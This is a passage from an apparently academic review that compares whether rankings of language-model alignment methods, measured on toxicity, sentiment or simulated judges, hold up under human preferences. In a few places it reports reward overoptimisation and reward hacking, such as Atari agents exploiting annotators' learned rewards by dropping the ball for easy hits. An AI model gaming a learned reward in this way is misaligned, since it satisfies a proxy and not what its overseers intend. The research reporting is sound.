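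Lu and colleagues had already tested this version on toxicity. It cut average maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.115 on their validation prompts, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Anyone choosing between the two versions by toxicity score would have picked the one that wrote less fluent and much less varied text.

Dubois and colleagues knew of the problem and reported that, in preliminary tests on a simple sentiment task, a stronger KL penalty could make up for any loss in perplexity. They therefore used a sentiment task to justify a design choice for instruction following, although their paper warns against relying on simpler tasks. Their final run used a KL weight of 0.05, the value Lu and colleagues had used for toxicity with all five bands.

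They made two more changes. The original method keeps every output it has sampled, but they emptied the pool after each round to save computation. They also dropped a term that encourages varied output, because even a small amount of it badly damaged fluency. They changed PPO too, but to make its training more stable. One of those changes, initializing the value function from the reward model, worked much better than the usual choice in early tests.

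The model and the reward were different as well. GPT-2 had been trained only to continue text, and its reward came from the same classifier that graded it. LLaMA had already been trained to follow instructions, and its reward came from a model that approximated the judges' preferences. Quark raised the learned reward during training, but its win rate did not rise. A flawed reward model can't be the whole explanation, because PPO improved using a reward model fitted to the same preferences.

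Finally, people never judged Quark's answers to instructions. Dubois and colleagues left Quark and binary reward conditioning out of their human evaluation because both had done poorly in development. The reversal is between exact and simulated measures, so it is evidence about human preferences only if the simulated judges rank these methods as people would.

These differences make AlpacaFarm weak evidence about the original Quark, but they do less to defend toxicity tests, because a laboratory that moves a method to a new goal will nearly always change the model, the reward and some of the settings. It needs a ranking that still holds after those changes.

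### A closer test on summaries

In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) removed some of these differences. They trained Quark on all five bands to summarise Reddit posts, starting from a six-billion-parameter model already trained on human summaries. The reward model was trained on human comparisons of summaries. They compared the resulting model with a publicly available PPO model for the same task.

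They also tested their own method, ALT, which follows Quark's loop but replaces the new tokens with ordinary words. For summaries, the five labels run from "Excellent" to "Horrible". The model has already learned what these words mean, whereas it has to learn new tokens from scratch.

| Method | Learned reward | Win rate against PPO, GPT-4 as judge | Average length | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
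| PPO | 3.38 | – | 67.5 | 116,000 |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% | 49.4 | 19,000 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% | 46.1 | 19,000 |

Quark scored higher than PPO on the learned reward but lost to it in nearly two thirds of GPT-4's comparisons. On news articles, which were not in the training data, Quark won 40% of comparisons. Together with the 2022 toxicity result, this is a better example of a reversal than AlpacaFarm, because it uses the full version of Quark, and Quark clearly raised the reward it was given.

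Neither summary length nor the amount of training data can on its own account for Quark's loss to PPO. PPO's summaries were 37% longer than Quark's, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. PPO had also trained on six times as many prompts. But ALT tied with PPO, although it wrote even shorter summaries than Quark and trained on only as many prompts as Quark.

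The comparison between ALT, which uses word labels, and Quark, which uses new tokens, favours the opposite view. ALT had the lower toxicity score (0.082 against 0.148), and on summaries it had the higher learned reward and the better record against PPO. The toxicity test therefore correctly predicted which of the two would do better on summaries, but it did not predict how Quark would compare with PPO. A simple test may be more reliable for choosing between two versions of one method than between methods that learn in different ways.

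The toxicity scores also come from different versions of Google's classifier. Quark scored 0.196 in 2022, but the same trained model scored 0.148 when Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored it in late 2023. That shift of 0.048 is more than twice Quark's original lead over PPO. Abadal Lloret and colleagues did not rescore PPO, so their claim that ALT cuts toxicity by 62% compared with PPO relies on a 2023 score for ALT and a 2022 score for PPO. The reduction is 45% when ALT is compared with the rescored Quark.

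### Conditional training, from web text to preferences

Conditional training, a method in the same family as Quark, also has a strong record on simple properties. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used reward labels from the start of training. They split each document into sentences, or each program into lines, scored each piece, and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it according to its score. They then trained a small GPT-2 model on the labeled data and, at test time, had it generate text after a "good" token.

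Despite the paper's title, programs supplied all the scores. A classifier measured toxicity, a detector counted pieces of personal information such as names and email addresses, and a style checker counted violations of PEP8, Python's style guide. The same three programs also scored the finished models.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also had the lowest score for personal information. Only filtering, which discards low-scoring documents before training, did better on code style, but it reduced the model's general ability more on that task. Conditional training was the only method that no single rival beat on both the target score and general ability in any of the three tasks.

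The other methods were less consistent. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but barely helped with personal information or code style. When a second model searched for prompts that would provoke bad outputs, unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. So the ranking of methods may differ even between two simple properties.

Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when fine-tuning ordinary models, but left it out of their comparison because it did not match supervised fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues also found reinforcement learning weaker on goals of this type.

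The ranking changed when the labels came from preferences. In AlpacaFarm, binary reward conditioning came last among the trained methods. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They trained on three public preference datasets and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets.

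Conditional training used a token to mark each answer as preferred or rejected. An offline version of PPO received the same information as a reward of +1 or −1, and DPO trained on the pairs. None of the methods sampled new outputs or used a learned reward model, so these factors can't explain the differences between them. DPO and offline PPO matched or beat conditional training at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Only DPO and offline PPO reached a win rate of 50%, and only on the two largest models.

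Model size also matters when comparing the two kinds of ranking. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, in models with up to seven billion parameters, none of these methods did much better than supervised fine-tuning alone. The toxicity and sentiment studies used much smaller models. A laboratory that tests methods on such a small model may get a clear ranking on toxicity but none on human preferences, and might then wrongly conclude that the methods satisfy people equally well.

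However, reward conditioning does not always lose on preference goals. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained 70-billion-parameter models with DPO, PPO and SteerLM, which conditions on separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They used a reward model trained on ratings from about 1,000 people. At test time they asked for maximum helpfulness, correctness and coherence, with medium complexity and verbosity.

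| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

Each benchmark has a different winner. SteerLM 2.0 leads on MT-Bench, which Wang and colleagues also used to choose the saved version of each model to evaluate. On Arena-Hard, both versions of SteerLM score slightly below the starting model, although the intervals overlap. SteerLM 2.0 goes beyond plain conditioning by sampling ten answers per prompt and giving more weight to those that fit the requested scores. This extended form of reward conditioning can compete with DPO and PPO on chat, but the results don't establish a general ranking.

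### Why simple properties may suit these methods

Reward conditioning learns from differences among outputs that the model already produces, and these include plenty of non-toxic examples. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation out of 25 for 52% of prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, only about 3% of outputs were toxic, so training mainly had to make them rarer. For a difficult instruction, however, the model's outputs may not include a very good answer at all.

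Wang and colleagues found some evidence that this variety matters. When they trained SteerLM on crowd-written conversations of uneven quality, it scored 0.69 points higher on MT-Bench than plain fine-tuning on the same data. The gain was 0.21 with conversations that were nearly all good and mostly written by a strong model. The baseline was also much higher in the second case, which may have left less room for improvement.

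The scores must also be comparable across prompts, because Quark sorts all outputs together. A toxicity score of 0.1 means much the same after any prompt, but a reward model fitted to comparisons has no such common scale. Wang and colleagues point out that adding any amount to all the scores for one prompt leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another.

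A simple calculation shows how much this can cost. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$ among answers to the same prompt and $\sigma_b$ between prompts. If we keep the top fifth of the whole pool, the answers we keep exceed the average for their own prompts by

$$1.40\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2}}$$

If prompts don't differ, the gain is 1.40 $\sigma_w$. If the two sources of variation are equal, it falls to 0.99 $\sigma_w$. If prompts vary three times as much as answers, it is only 0.44 $\sigma_w$, because the top band is mostly answers to prompts that happen to score highly.

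Abadal Lloret and colleagues encountered this problem in summarization. They sampled 96 outputs per prompt and sorted them separately for each prompt, a change they found "crucial for training". Dubois and colleagues describe no such adjustment in their version of Quark. PPO corrects for much of the difference between prompts through its value function, and expert iteration avoids the problem by choosing the best output for each instruction. This may partly explain why both methods did better than Quark in AlpacaFarm, though Dubois and colleagues did not test it directly.

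Simple properties also give the model more feedback per word. In their toxicity experiment, Abadal Lloret and colleagues limited outputs to 20 tokens, and one insult could account for most of the score. AlpacaFarm allowed answers of up to 300 tokens, with a single reward for the whole answer that doesn't show which parts made it good. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked much better when they labelled each sentence or line rather than whole documents, as this explanation predicts.

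Labels also have to be consistent. Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced their five fixed labels with free-form comments from GPT-3.5. The resulting model was no better than its starting point and won 33% of comparisons with PPO. They suspect the comments were too inconsistent, since GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary. A fixed toxicity classifier avoids this problem.

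Lu and colleagues' sentiment results do not fit this account well. When GPT-2 continued negative prompts, almost none of its outputs were positive, so good examples should have been scarce. Yet Quark led PPO by 3.4 points on these prompts and by only 0.9 points on neutral prompts, where half of GPT-2's outputs were already positive. The pattern was the same when the goal was negative sentiment. Repeated sampling may have let Quark find outputs that were rare at first, or it may have transferred what it learned on easier prompts. Either way, a shortage of good examples in the starting model does not necessarily favour PPO.

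Scores on preference benchmarks also depend on surface properties of the text. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) trained models with PPO on simple, hand-designed rewards. Rewarding length alone improved scores on chat benchmarks over supervised fine-tuning, even though the score from a gold reward model fell sharply. A reward that also accounted for repetition and relevance beat a large open reward model on Vicuna-Bench and MT-Bench. The experiment varied the reward but always used PPO, so it cannot be used to rank Quark against PPO. It does mean that a method good at controlling simple properties could score well with automatic judges if someone chose the right properties, and that those scores might be weak evidence that the answers were better.

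## The view that simulated feedback works if it copies human error

Dubois and colleagues think the simulated judges that rated Quark poorly on instruction-following rank methods much as people would. On this view, a researcher can replace people with language models throughout an experiment and still rank the methods correctly, provided the models reproduce both people's average verdict and the disagreement and noise in human labels.

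The condition about noise is unusual because developers normally want the automatic judge that agrees with people most often. In a 2023 talk, Dubois and colleagues argued that the variance in human feedback "is actually an important aspect" of the problem. Inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, and a method that optimises hard is then more likely to exploit the model's mistakes. A judge whose labels are almost always consistent removes this difficulty, so methods that would do worse with people may rank higher under it.

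### How AlpacaFarm imitates a crowd

Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators from several OpenAI models. They varied the format and worked examples in the prompts so that the annotators would disagree with one another as people do. They also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate how a single person gives inconsistent answers.

They used the flipped labels only for training. When grading the finished models, they used the same 13 annotators without the flips, because flips can't change the order of the models. If the annotators prefer a model's output on a share $w$ of prompts, random flips change the measured share to

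$$0.75\,w+0.25\,(1-w)=0.25+0.5\,w$$

A model with a true win rate of 60% would score 55%, and one with 40% would score 45%, so the gap between them would halve but their order would stay the same.

The same arithmetic applies to each comparison in training. If the annotators would choose one answer over another 80% of the time, that answer is preferred in 65% of the noisy labels. This is still a majority, but its margin over 50% is half as large, so detecting the preference takes at least four times as many labels. With a fixed number of labels, the reward model will therefore make more mistakes.

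Simulated feedback is also cheaper and faster. Dubois and colleagues estimate that an experiment costs $70 and takes hours in simulation, compared with $3,150 and days with people.

### Six methods with both scores

To validate the simulator, Dubois and colleagues trained and graded each method twice, once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. For the second, crowd workers compared pairs of outputs on 10,000 instructions, the researchers trained models with each method on those labels, and crowd workers then compared the trained models' outputs with Davinci003's. This is a more demanding test than checking whether two judges agree about a fixed set of outputs, because the models differ between the two versions. However, the versions were not fully independent, because the researchers used the simulation to choose the range of settings they tried with human data.

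The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. That figure includes GPT-4, ChatGPT, an older OpenAI model and the original LLaMA, none of which Dubois and colleagues trained, so for these models only the judge differed between the rankings. They also make a high correlation easy to get, because almost any judge would put GPT-4 at the top and a model with no instruction training at the bottom. Without these four models, the correlation is 0.94.

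The table shows the six methods behind the second figure. The last two columns give the change in win rate from the starting point, plain fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

| Method | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) | Simulated gain | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 | +5.2 | +1.4 |
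| Plain fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 | +2.5 | −3.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 | – | – |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred outputs | 36.6 | 37.9 | −0.1 | −6.4 |

Only the two versions of plain fine-tuning change places. Each moves by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 2 and

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 2}{6\times 35}=0.94$$

With six methods, a correlation this high would occur by chance once in 120 tries, which is fairly strong evidence of some agreement. But two of the six are versions of plain fine-tuning, which doesn't learn from preferences. The other four matter most for comparing alignment methods. They came out in the same order in both rankings, which would happen by chance once in 24 tries. People also never evaluated Quark and binary reward conditioning, the methods at the bottom of the simulated ranking.

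The sizes of the gains in simulation and with people agree less closely than the ranks do. PPO gained about 10 points both in simulation and with people. Further fine-tuning on preferred outputs made no difference in simulation, but with people it lost 6.4 points, more than twice the standard error of about 2.4. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation and only 1.4 with people, although the errors are too large to be sure that the two gains differ. A laboratory relying on the simulation would have chosen the best method correctly, but it might have misjudged whether expert iteration was worth the resources it takes.

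The choice of instructions also affects the rankings. Dubois and colleagues used the same simulated judges to regrade 11 systems on 200 real requests from a public demonstration of their earlier model. The rank correlation with the original evaluation was 0.90, slightly lower than the 0.98 they found when they replaced simulated feedback with human feedback.

### A judge that was too consistent

The most informative test replaced the 13 simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt. That prompt agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, as often as the full pool did and almost as often as another crowd worker (66%). Some other single prompts agreed more often, one of them 68% of the time. A developer choosing a judge by agreement alone would have had no reason to build the pool.

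The judges differed greatly in how much their labels varied. Dubois and colleagues measured this variation by how often one label from a source disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Rate of departure from its own majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 annotators, no flips | 0.26 |
| Crowd workers | 0.35 |
| 13 annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |

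They then ran PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration with each kind of feedback and gradually optimised harder by taking more PPO steps or drawing more samples. With human labels, and with the noisy simulated ones, win rates rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. With the single GPT-4 prompt, they found no such fall, and best-of-1024 finished far ahead of PPO. People had preferred PPO, which had a win rate of 55.1%, compared with 50.7% for best-of-n. The noisy simulated feedback and the more consistent single prompt agreed with people equally well, but only the noisy feedback ranked PPO first, as people did.

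A likely explanation is that a reward model trained on consistent labels has fewer errors to exploit, so the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers is usually a good one. With noisy labels, it is more often one that the reward model scores too highly.

However, the experiment changed the grader as well as the training labels, since each source also judged the models trained on it. The results may differ simply because the single prompt favoured different answers. Two findings suggest that the training labels were responsible. Random flips in the judge's grades cannot reorder the models, and in a finer ablation most of the overoptimisation came from the flips rather than from the variety among the 13 annotators. That ablation measured the fall in win rates and did not directly test which method ranked first.

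The simulator also copies human annotators only roughly. Its simulated annotators were noisier than the crowd workers when some labels were flipped, and more consistent when none were. Dubois and colleagues matched the general pattern of human learning curves, but another crowd might need a different amount of noise.

### The ranking transferred but the model did not

Dubois and colleagues asked people to grade models trained on simulated feedback, to test whether a developer could skip human labels altogether and release the model that did best in simulation.

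| Model | Source of training labels | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | crowd workers | 55 |
| Best-of-16 | crowd workers | 51 |
| PPO | single GPT-4 prompt | 50 |
| Plain fine-tuning | none | 44 |
| PPO | 13 annotators with flips | 43 |

PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels did no better with human judges than the model it started from, although it gained 10 points with the simulated judges. The simulation therefore identified PPO as the best method but did not produce a better model. A laboratory that uses simulation to choose a method must still pay for human labels afterward.

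Comparing methods with the single GPT-4 prompt gave the wrong winner, but training on its more consistent labels produced a model that people liked better. No single simulator is best for both comparing methods and training models, because noise that makes the comparison realistic also makes the training data worse.

The result also gives some support to the view that methods have a general ability to optimise. The gain did not hold when the judge changed, so the simulated judges and the crowd workers must have rewarded somewhat different answers, yet the four preference methods kept their order. Their settings carried over less well, because the learned rewards were on different scales. Dubois and colleagues found that the suitable strength of the KL penalty differed between simulated and human feedback for this reason, so a laboratory that copies the winning method's settings along with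 the method could get a poor result.

They list other limits. Their instructions were simple single requests, and every model they trained started from LLaMA 7B. The human results came from a small group of crowd workers who favoured longer answers, as the simulated annotators did. The simulated annotators also favoured answers from the model that powered them, which could distort a comparison if only some methods used that model's text for training.

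Later simulators have used other kinds of noise. *DxHF* (2025), which studies ways of helping people compare long texts, uses a language model to score two answers. The simulated annotator is more likely to choose the higher-scoring answer when the gap between the scores is larger, and an adjustable parameter sets how consistently it does so. Most errors therefore occur when the scores are close, whereas AlpacaFarm flips obvious and difficult choices equally often.

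### Human labels with a known reward

Nobody has an exact score for how helpful a chat answer is, so when people and simulated judges disagree, researchers can't tell which of them led to better training. Video games and simulated robot tasks do have exact scores. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, train it on people's judgements and then use the score to grade it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared human feedback with synthetic feedback on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent trained to maximise the model's predictions as new comparisons arrived. The synthetic teacher always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

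On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On most of the games, they performed about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling may explain the shortfall. Their explanation fits the idea that human feedback resembles perfect feedback with some noise added.

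Results on two tasks do not fit this view. A four-legged robot learned better from people's labels than from perfect ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's score with the same type of algorithm. Adding random errors to perfect labels would not be expected to produce these improvements, which came from useful guidance that people added and the true reward lacked.

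Christiano and colleagues compared six modified versions of their method, including one that chose its questions at random and one with a single reward model instead of several, but only with synthetic labels. They used human labels with only one version, which they ran once per task, so they did not find out whether human labels would change the ranking of methods.

One of those modified versions, which collected all its labels at the start of training, complicates AlpacaFarm's explanation. In Pong, its agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The labels contained no errors, but they covered only early behaviour, so the reward model captured only part of the goal. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without noisy labels, and a simulator with realistic noise could still give misleading results if it collected labels at different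 times from the real project.

### Mistakes and different goals

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, measured how much of the gap between human and synthetic labels came from random mistakes. They trained agents on nine games, first with recordings of an expert player and then with preferences. Human labels worked better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

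The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the synthetic labels at various rates. Errors at the human rate had little effect in most games, but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the poor result in one of the three games.

The rest came from what the annotators were trying to teach. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips where the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour.

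The kind of noise AlpacaFarm adds would not reproduce these failures, because flipping a quarter of the labels weakens a preference for scoring points but does not turn it into a preference for hitting the ball. A simulator would have to copy the annotators' priorities to predict the results in Pong.

Like Christiano and colleagues, Ibarz and colleagues used human preferences with only one of their training setups, so neither study tests how methods rank on human feedback. The Ibarz study does suggest that a ranking could change if annotators teach a slightly different goal from the intended one, because a method that follows the learned reward more closely would suffer more. This could happen even if the annotators' labels were perfectly consistent.

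### Scripted teachers with built-in errors

Human labelling is too slow for a benchmark that researchers want to run every day. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore wrote scripted teachers that know the true reward but make particular kinds of error. The basic teacher compares two clips of $H$ steps and prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1\succ 0)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^1\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^1\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^0\big)}$$

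where $r_t^1$ and $r_t^0$ are the true rewards of the two clips at step $t$. In this formula, $\beta$ sets how consistent the teacher is and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the teacher always picks the better clip. At $\beta=0$ it guesses. The discount $\gamma$ makes it short-sighted by giving more weight to the end of the clip. At $\gamma=0.9$, the value they used, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

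They tested a perfect teacher and five imperfect ones:

- The stochastic teacher uses $\beta=1$, so it errs mostly on close calls. It chooses correctly 88% of the time when the total rewards differ by 2, but only 55% when they differ by 0.2.
- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious the choice.
- The short-sighted teacher uses $\gamma=0.9$.
- One teacher skips a comparison when neither clip is good enough.
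- Another calls it a tie when the clips have similar rewards.

Lee and colleagues compared two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any reward, then reuses old experience by relabelling it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers, so the kind of error affected their scores much more clearly than their ranking.

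B-Pref compared only two methods, though, so the ranking could change only by reversing. More importantly, no people supplied labels. The benchmark can therefore test whether a ranking survives the errors its designers programmed, but not whether real teachers make those errors.

The approach is still used. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the B-Pref teachers to feedback on single clips to test robustness to imperfect labels. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares a new method with PEBBLE and other baselines on six control tasks, using feedback simulated from each environment's reward.

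### Crowd labels on the same tasks

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) provide the best test of whether the ranking of methods changes when people replace a scripted teacher. They recruited about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning and had them compare clips from standard datasets of recorded behaviour. A scripted teacher labelled the same kind of data using the true reward. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used it to score the recordings for three offline learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC).

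They also used two reward model designs. The simpler one scores each moment separately, and the other is a transformer that takes earlier moments into account. The table shows the average score on the true reward for each of the six combinations of algorithm and reward model, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

| Tasks | Labels | IQL, simple | IQL, transformer | CQL, simple | CQL, transformer | TD3BC, simple | TD3BC, transformer |
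|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping | scripted | 73.7 | 69.9 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 74.8 | 63.3 |
| Running and hopping | crowd | 73.3 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| Mazes | scripted | 58.9 | 57.7 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 28.4 | 21.6 |
| Mazes | crowd | 55.9 | 56.1 | 37.1 | 50.1 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand | scripted | 53.5 | 55.4 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Robot hand | crowd | 49.3 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

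For both the mazes and the robot hand, IQL came first, CQL second and TD3BC third with both kinds of labels and both reward models. Across all six combinations of algorithm and reward model, the rank correlation between scripted and crowd labels was 0.89 for the mazes and 0.94 for the robot hand.

For running and hopping, it is only 0.37. With the simple reward model, TD3BC narrowly led IQL on scripted labels but fell more than 20 points behind it on crowd labels. With the transformer, IQL led on scripted labels but trailed TD3BC on crowd labels. Because these reversals go in opposite directions, they do not show that crowd labels suit one algorithm better. TD3BC's results seem to depend heavily on which reward model it uses. Yuan and colleagues averaged only three runs per score, and another three might give a different order.

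Replacing the true reward with any learned reward could affect rankings more than the source of the labels does. On the robot hand tasks, TD3BC averaged 14.2 and CQL only 2.1 when trained on the true reward. With rewards learned from either scripted or human labels, CQL scored above 40, well ahead of TD3BC. CQL's score with the true reward is suspiciously low, since it failed almost completely even on recordings of expert behaviour. But a researcher who chose between the two by their scores when trained on the true reward would have picked the wrong one for both kinds of labels.

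Yuan and colleagues also tested Atari games and simulated driving, but with only one algorithm in each, so those results can't show how algorithms rank. The results again show that human labels can be better than perfect scripted ones. In driving, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 70% for a carefully written reward with eight components. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripted teachers score each clip too narrowly, while people consider what the behaviour is leading to.

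These human labels were unusually clean. The crowd workers saw five examples annotated by experts, and Yuan and colleagues discarded the labels of those who did badly on hidden comparisons with known answers. On a left-turn driving task, the resulting labels matched the experts' labels 98% of the time. A simulator that flipped a quarter of its labels would be a poor model of this crowd. The right amount of noise depends on how a project recruits, instructs and checks its annotators.

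### Recent checks with people

Newer control methods sometimes include a human trial, but these trials are usually small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted and human teachers for its own method, VOTP. The average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5. On one set of walking data, however, it fell from 108.1 to 90.8. A rival method that scored 100 there with both teachers would lose to VOTP under the scripted teacher and beat it under the human one, so a small average change doesn't guarantee a stable order. (The scripted scores for two of the robot-arm tasks are identical, including their errors, so one may be a copying mistake.)

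*LEMUR* (2026) trains agents to balance the wishes of several teachers. To test it with human feedback, the researchers acted as two teachers. One wanted a simulated cheetah to run fast, and the other wanted it to move calmly with little effort. Each answered 200 questions in under half an hour, and the method learned behaviour that balanced the two preferences. The paper presents this as a demonstration that human feedback is feasible, not as a measure of how non-experts behave.

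When people score an agent as they watch it act, their standards change over time, an inconsistency that fixed error rates leave out. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) turns these scores into comparisons and combines the judgements of several people. On more complex tasks, it did better than training on dense rewards designed by experts. Tests using a simulated teacher with constant standards would understate the benefit of such a method, because they would leave out one of the problems it corrects.

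### Errors that have a direction

Recent work on chat also questions whether human error resembles random flips. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, form a preference on the spot or interpret the same question differently. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

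AlpacaFarm's flips add noise without changing which answer the simulated annotators favour overall, whereas the annotators in these datasets did change the overall verdict. More labels would eventually average out random flips, but if the annotators' errors are biased in one direction, more labels will teach the reward model that bias more precisely. The two kinds of error can therefore favour different methods, particularly when one method uses far more feedback than another.

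Defenders of the simulation view can reply that a designer may copy biases as well as noise. B-Pref's short-sighted teacher already does this in a simple way, and AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators prefer long answers, as people do. This reply is reasonable, but biases are harder to copy than noise. A designer can choose a flip rate from a modest sample of repeated labels. Learning what annotators misjudge on a new task, and in which direction, takes much more human data.

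The choice of error model also determines which improvements a researcher can detect. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to doubtful labels. The paper reports that the method outperforms widely used alternatives on alignment benchmarks. If every simulated annotator made random errors at the same rate, none would be less reliable than the others, and the method might look no better than plain DPO.

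## The view that there is no stable ranking to carry over

The three views so far assume that alignment methods have a ranking on human preferences, and differ over which easily run test reveals it. A fourth view is that no such ranking exists. If the order of methods changes from one exact objective to another, or from one set of human preferences to another, we should expect it to change between exact objectives and human preferences too. Quark's poor result on instructions would then need no special explanation involving toxicity or sentiment.

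This view also lowers the standard that an exact objective has to meet. Suppose the ranking of methods by human preferences on summaries has a correlation of only 0.65 with the ranking by human preferences on chat. A mathematics test whose ranking had a correlation of 0.6 with the chat ranking would then be almost as useful for predicting it as human labels on summaries, and far cheaper.

### One mathematics benchmark at four model sizes

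Li's GSM8K and MATH scores appeared earlier as an example of zero rank correlation. Li completed about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models in OXRL, a framework in which 51 methods share the same code for loading models, feeding in data and grading answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, counting an answer as correct only if it follows the prescribed format. IPO is a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and SGRPO is a form of GRPO.

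| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

When model size increases from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SimPO rises from last to first among the five offline methods on the same benchmark, and supervised fine-tuning falls from first to last. The rank correlation between the rankings at the two sizes is −0.9. A laboratory that compared methods only on the smaller model to save money would have discarded the one that did best on the larger model.

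The comparison between GSM8K and MATH is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. Li trained every model on GSM8K and used MATH only for testing, so the MATH scores measure how far the trained models generalise, not which method would work best for training on competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model's average stayed within 0.29 points of the starting model's at 1.5 billion parameters and within 0.56 points at 7 billion, so there was little difference between the methods to rank.

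Li also trained DPO and 19 variants of it at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would pass by luck, so Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard, and SimPO did significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points. But the test could detect only large differences. The variant ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points and still didn't pass, although Li states that five runs are enough to detect a difference of about one point. The variants could easily have a real order with gaps of two or three points.

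### How much of the reversal is real

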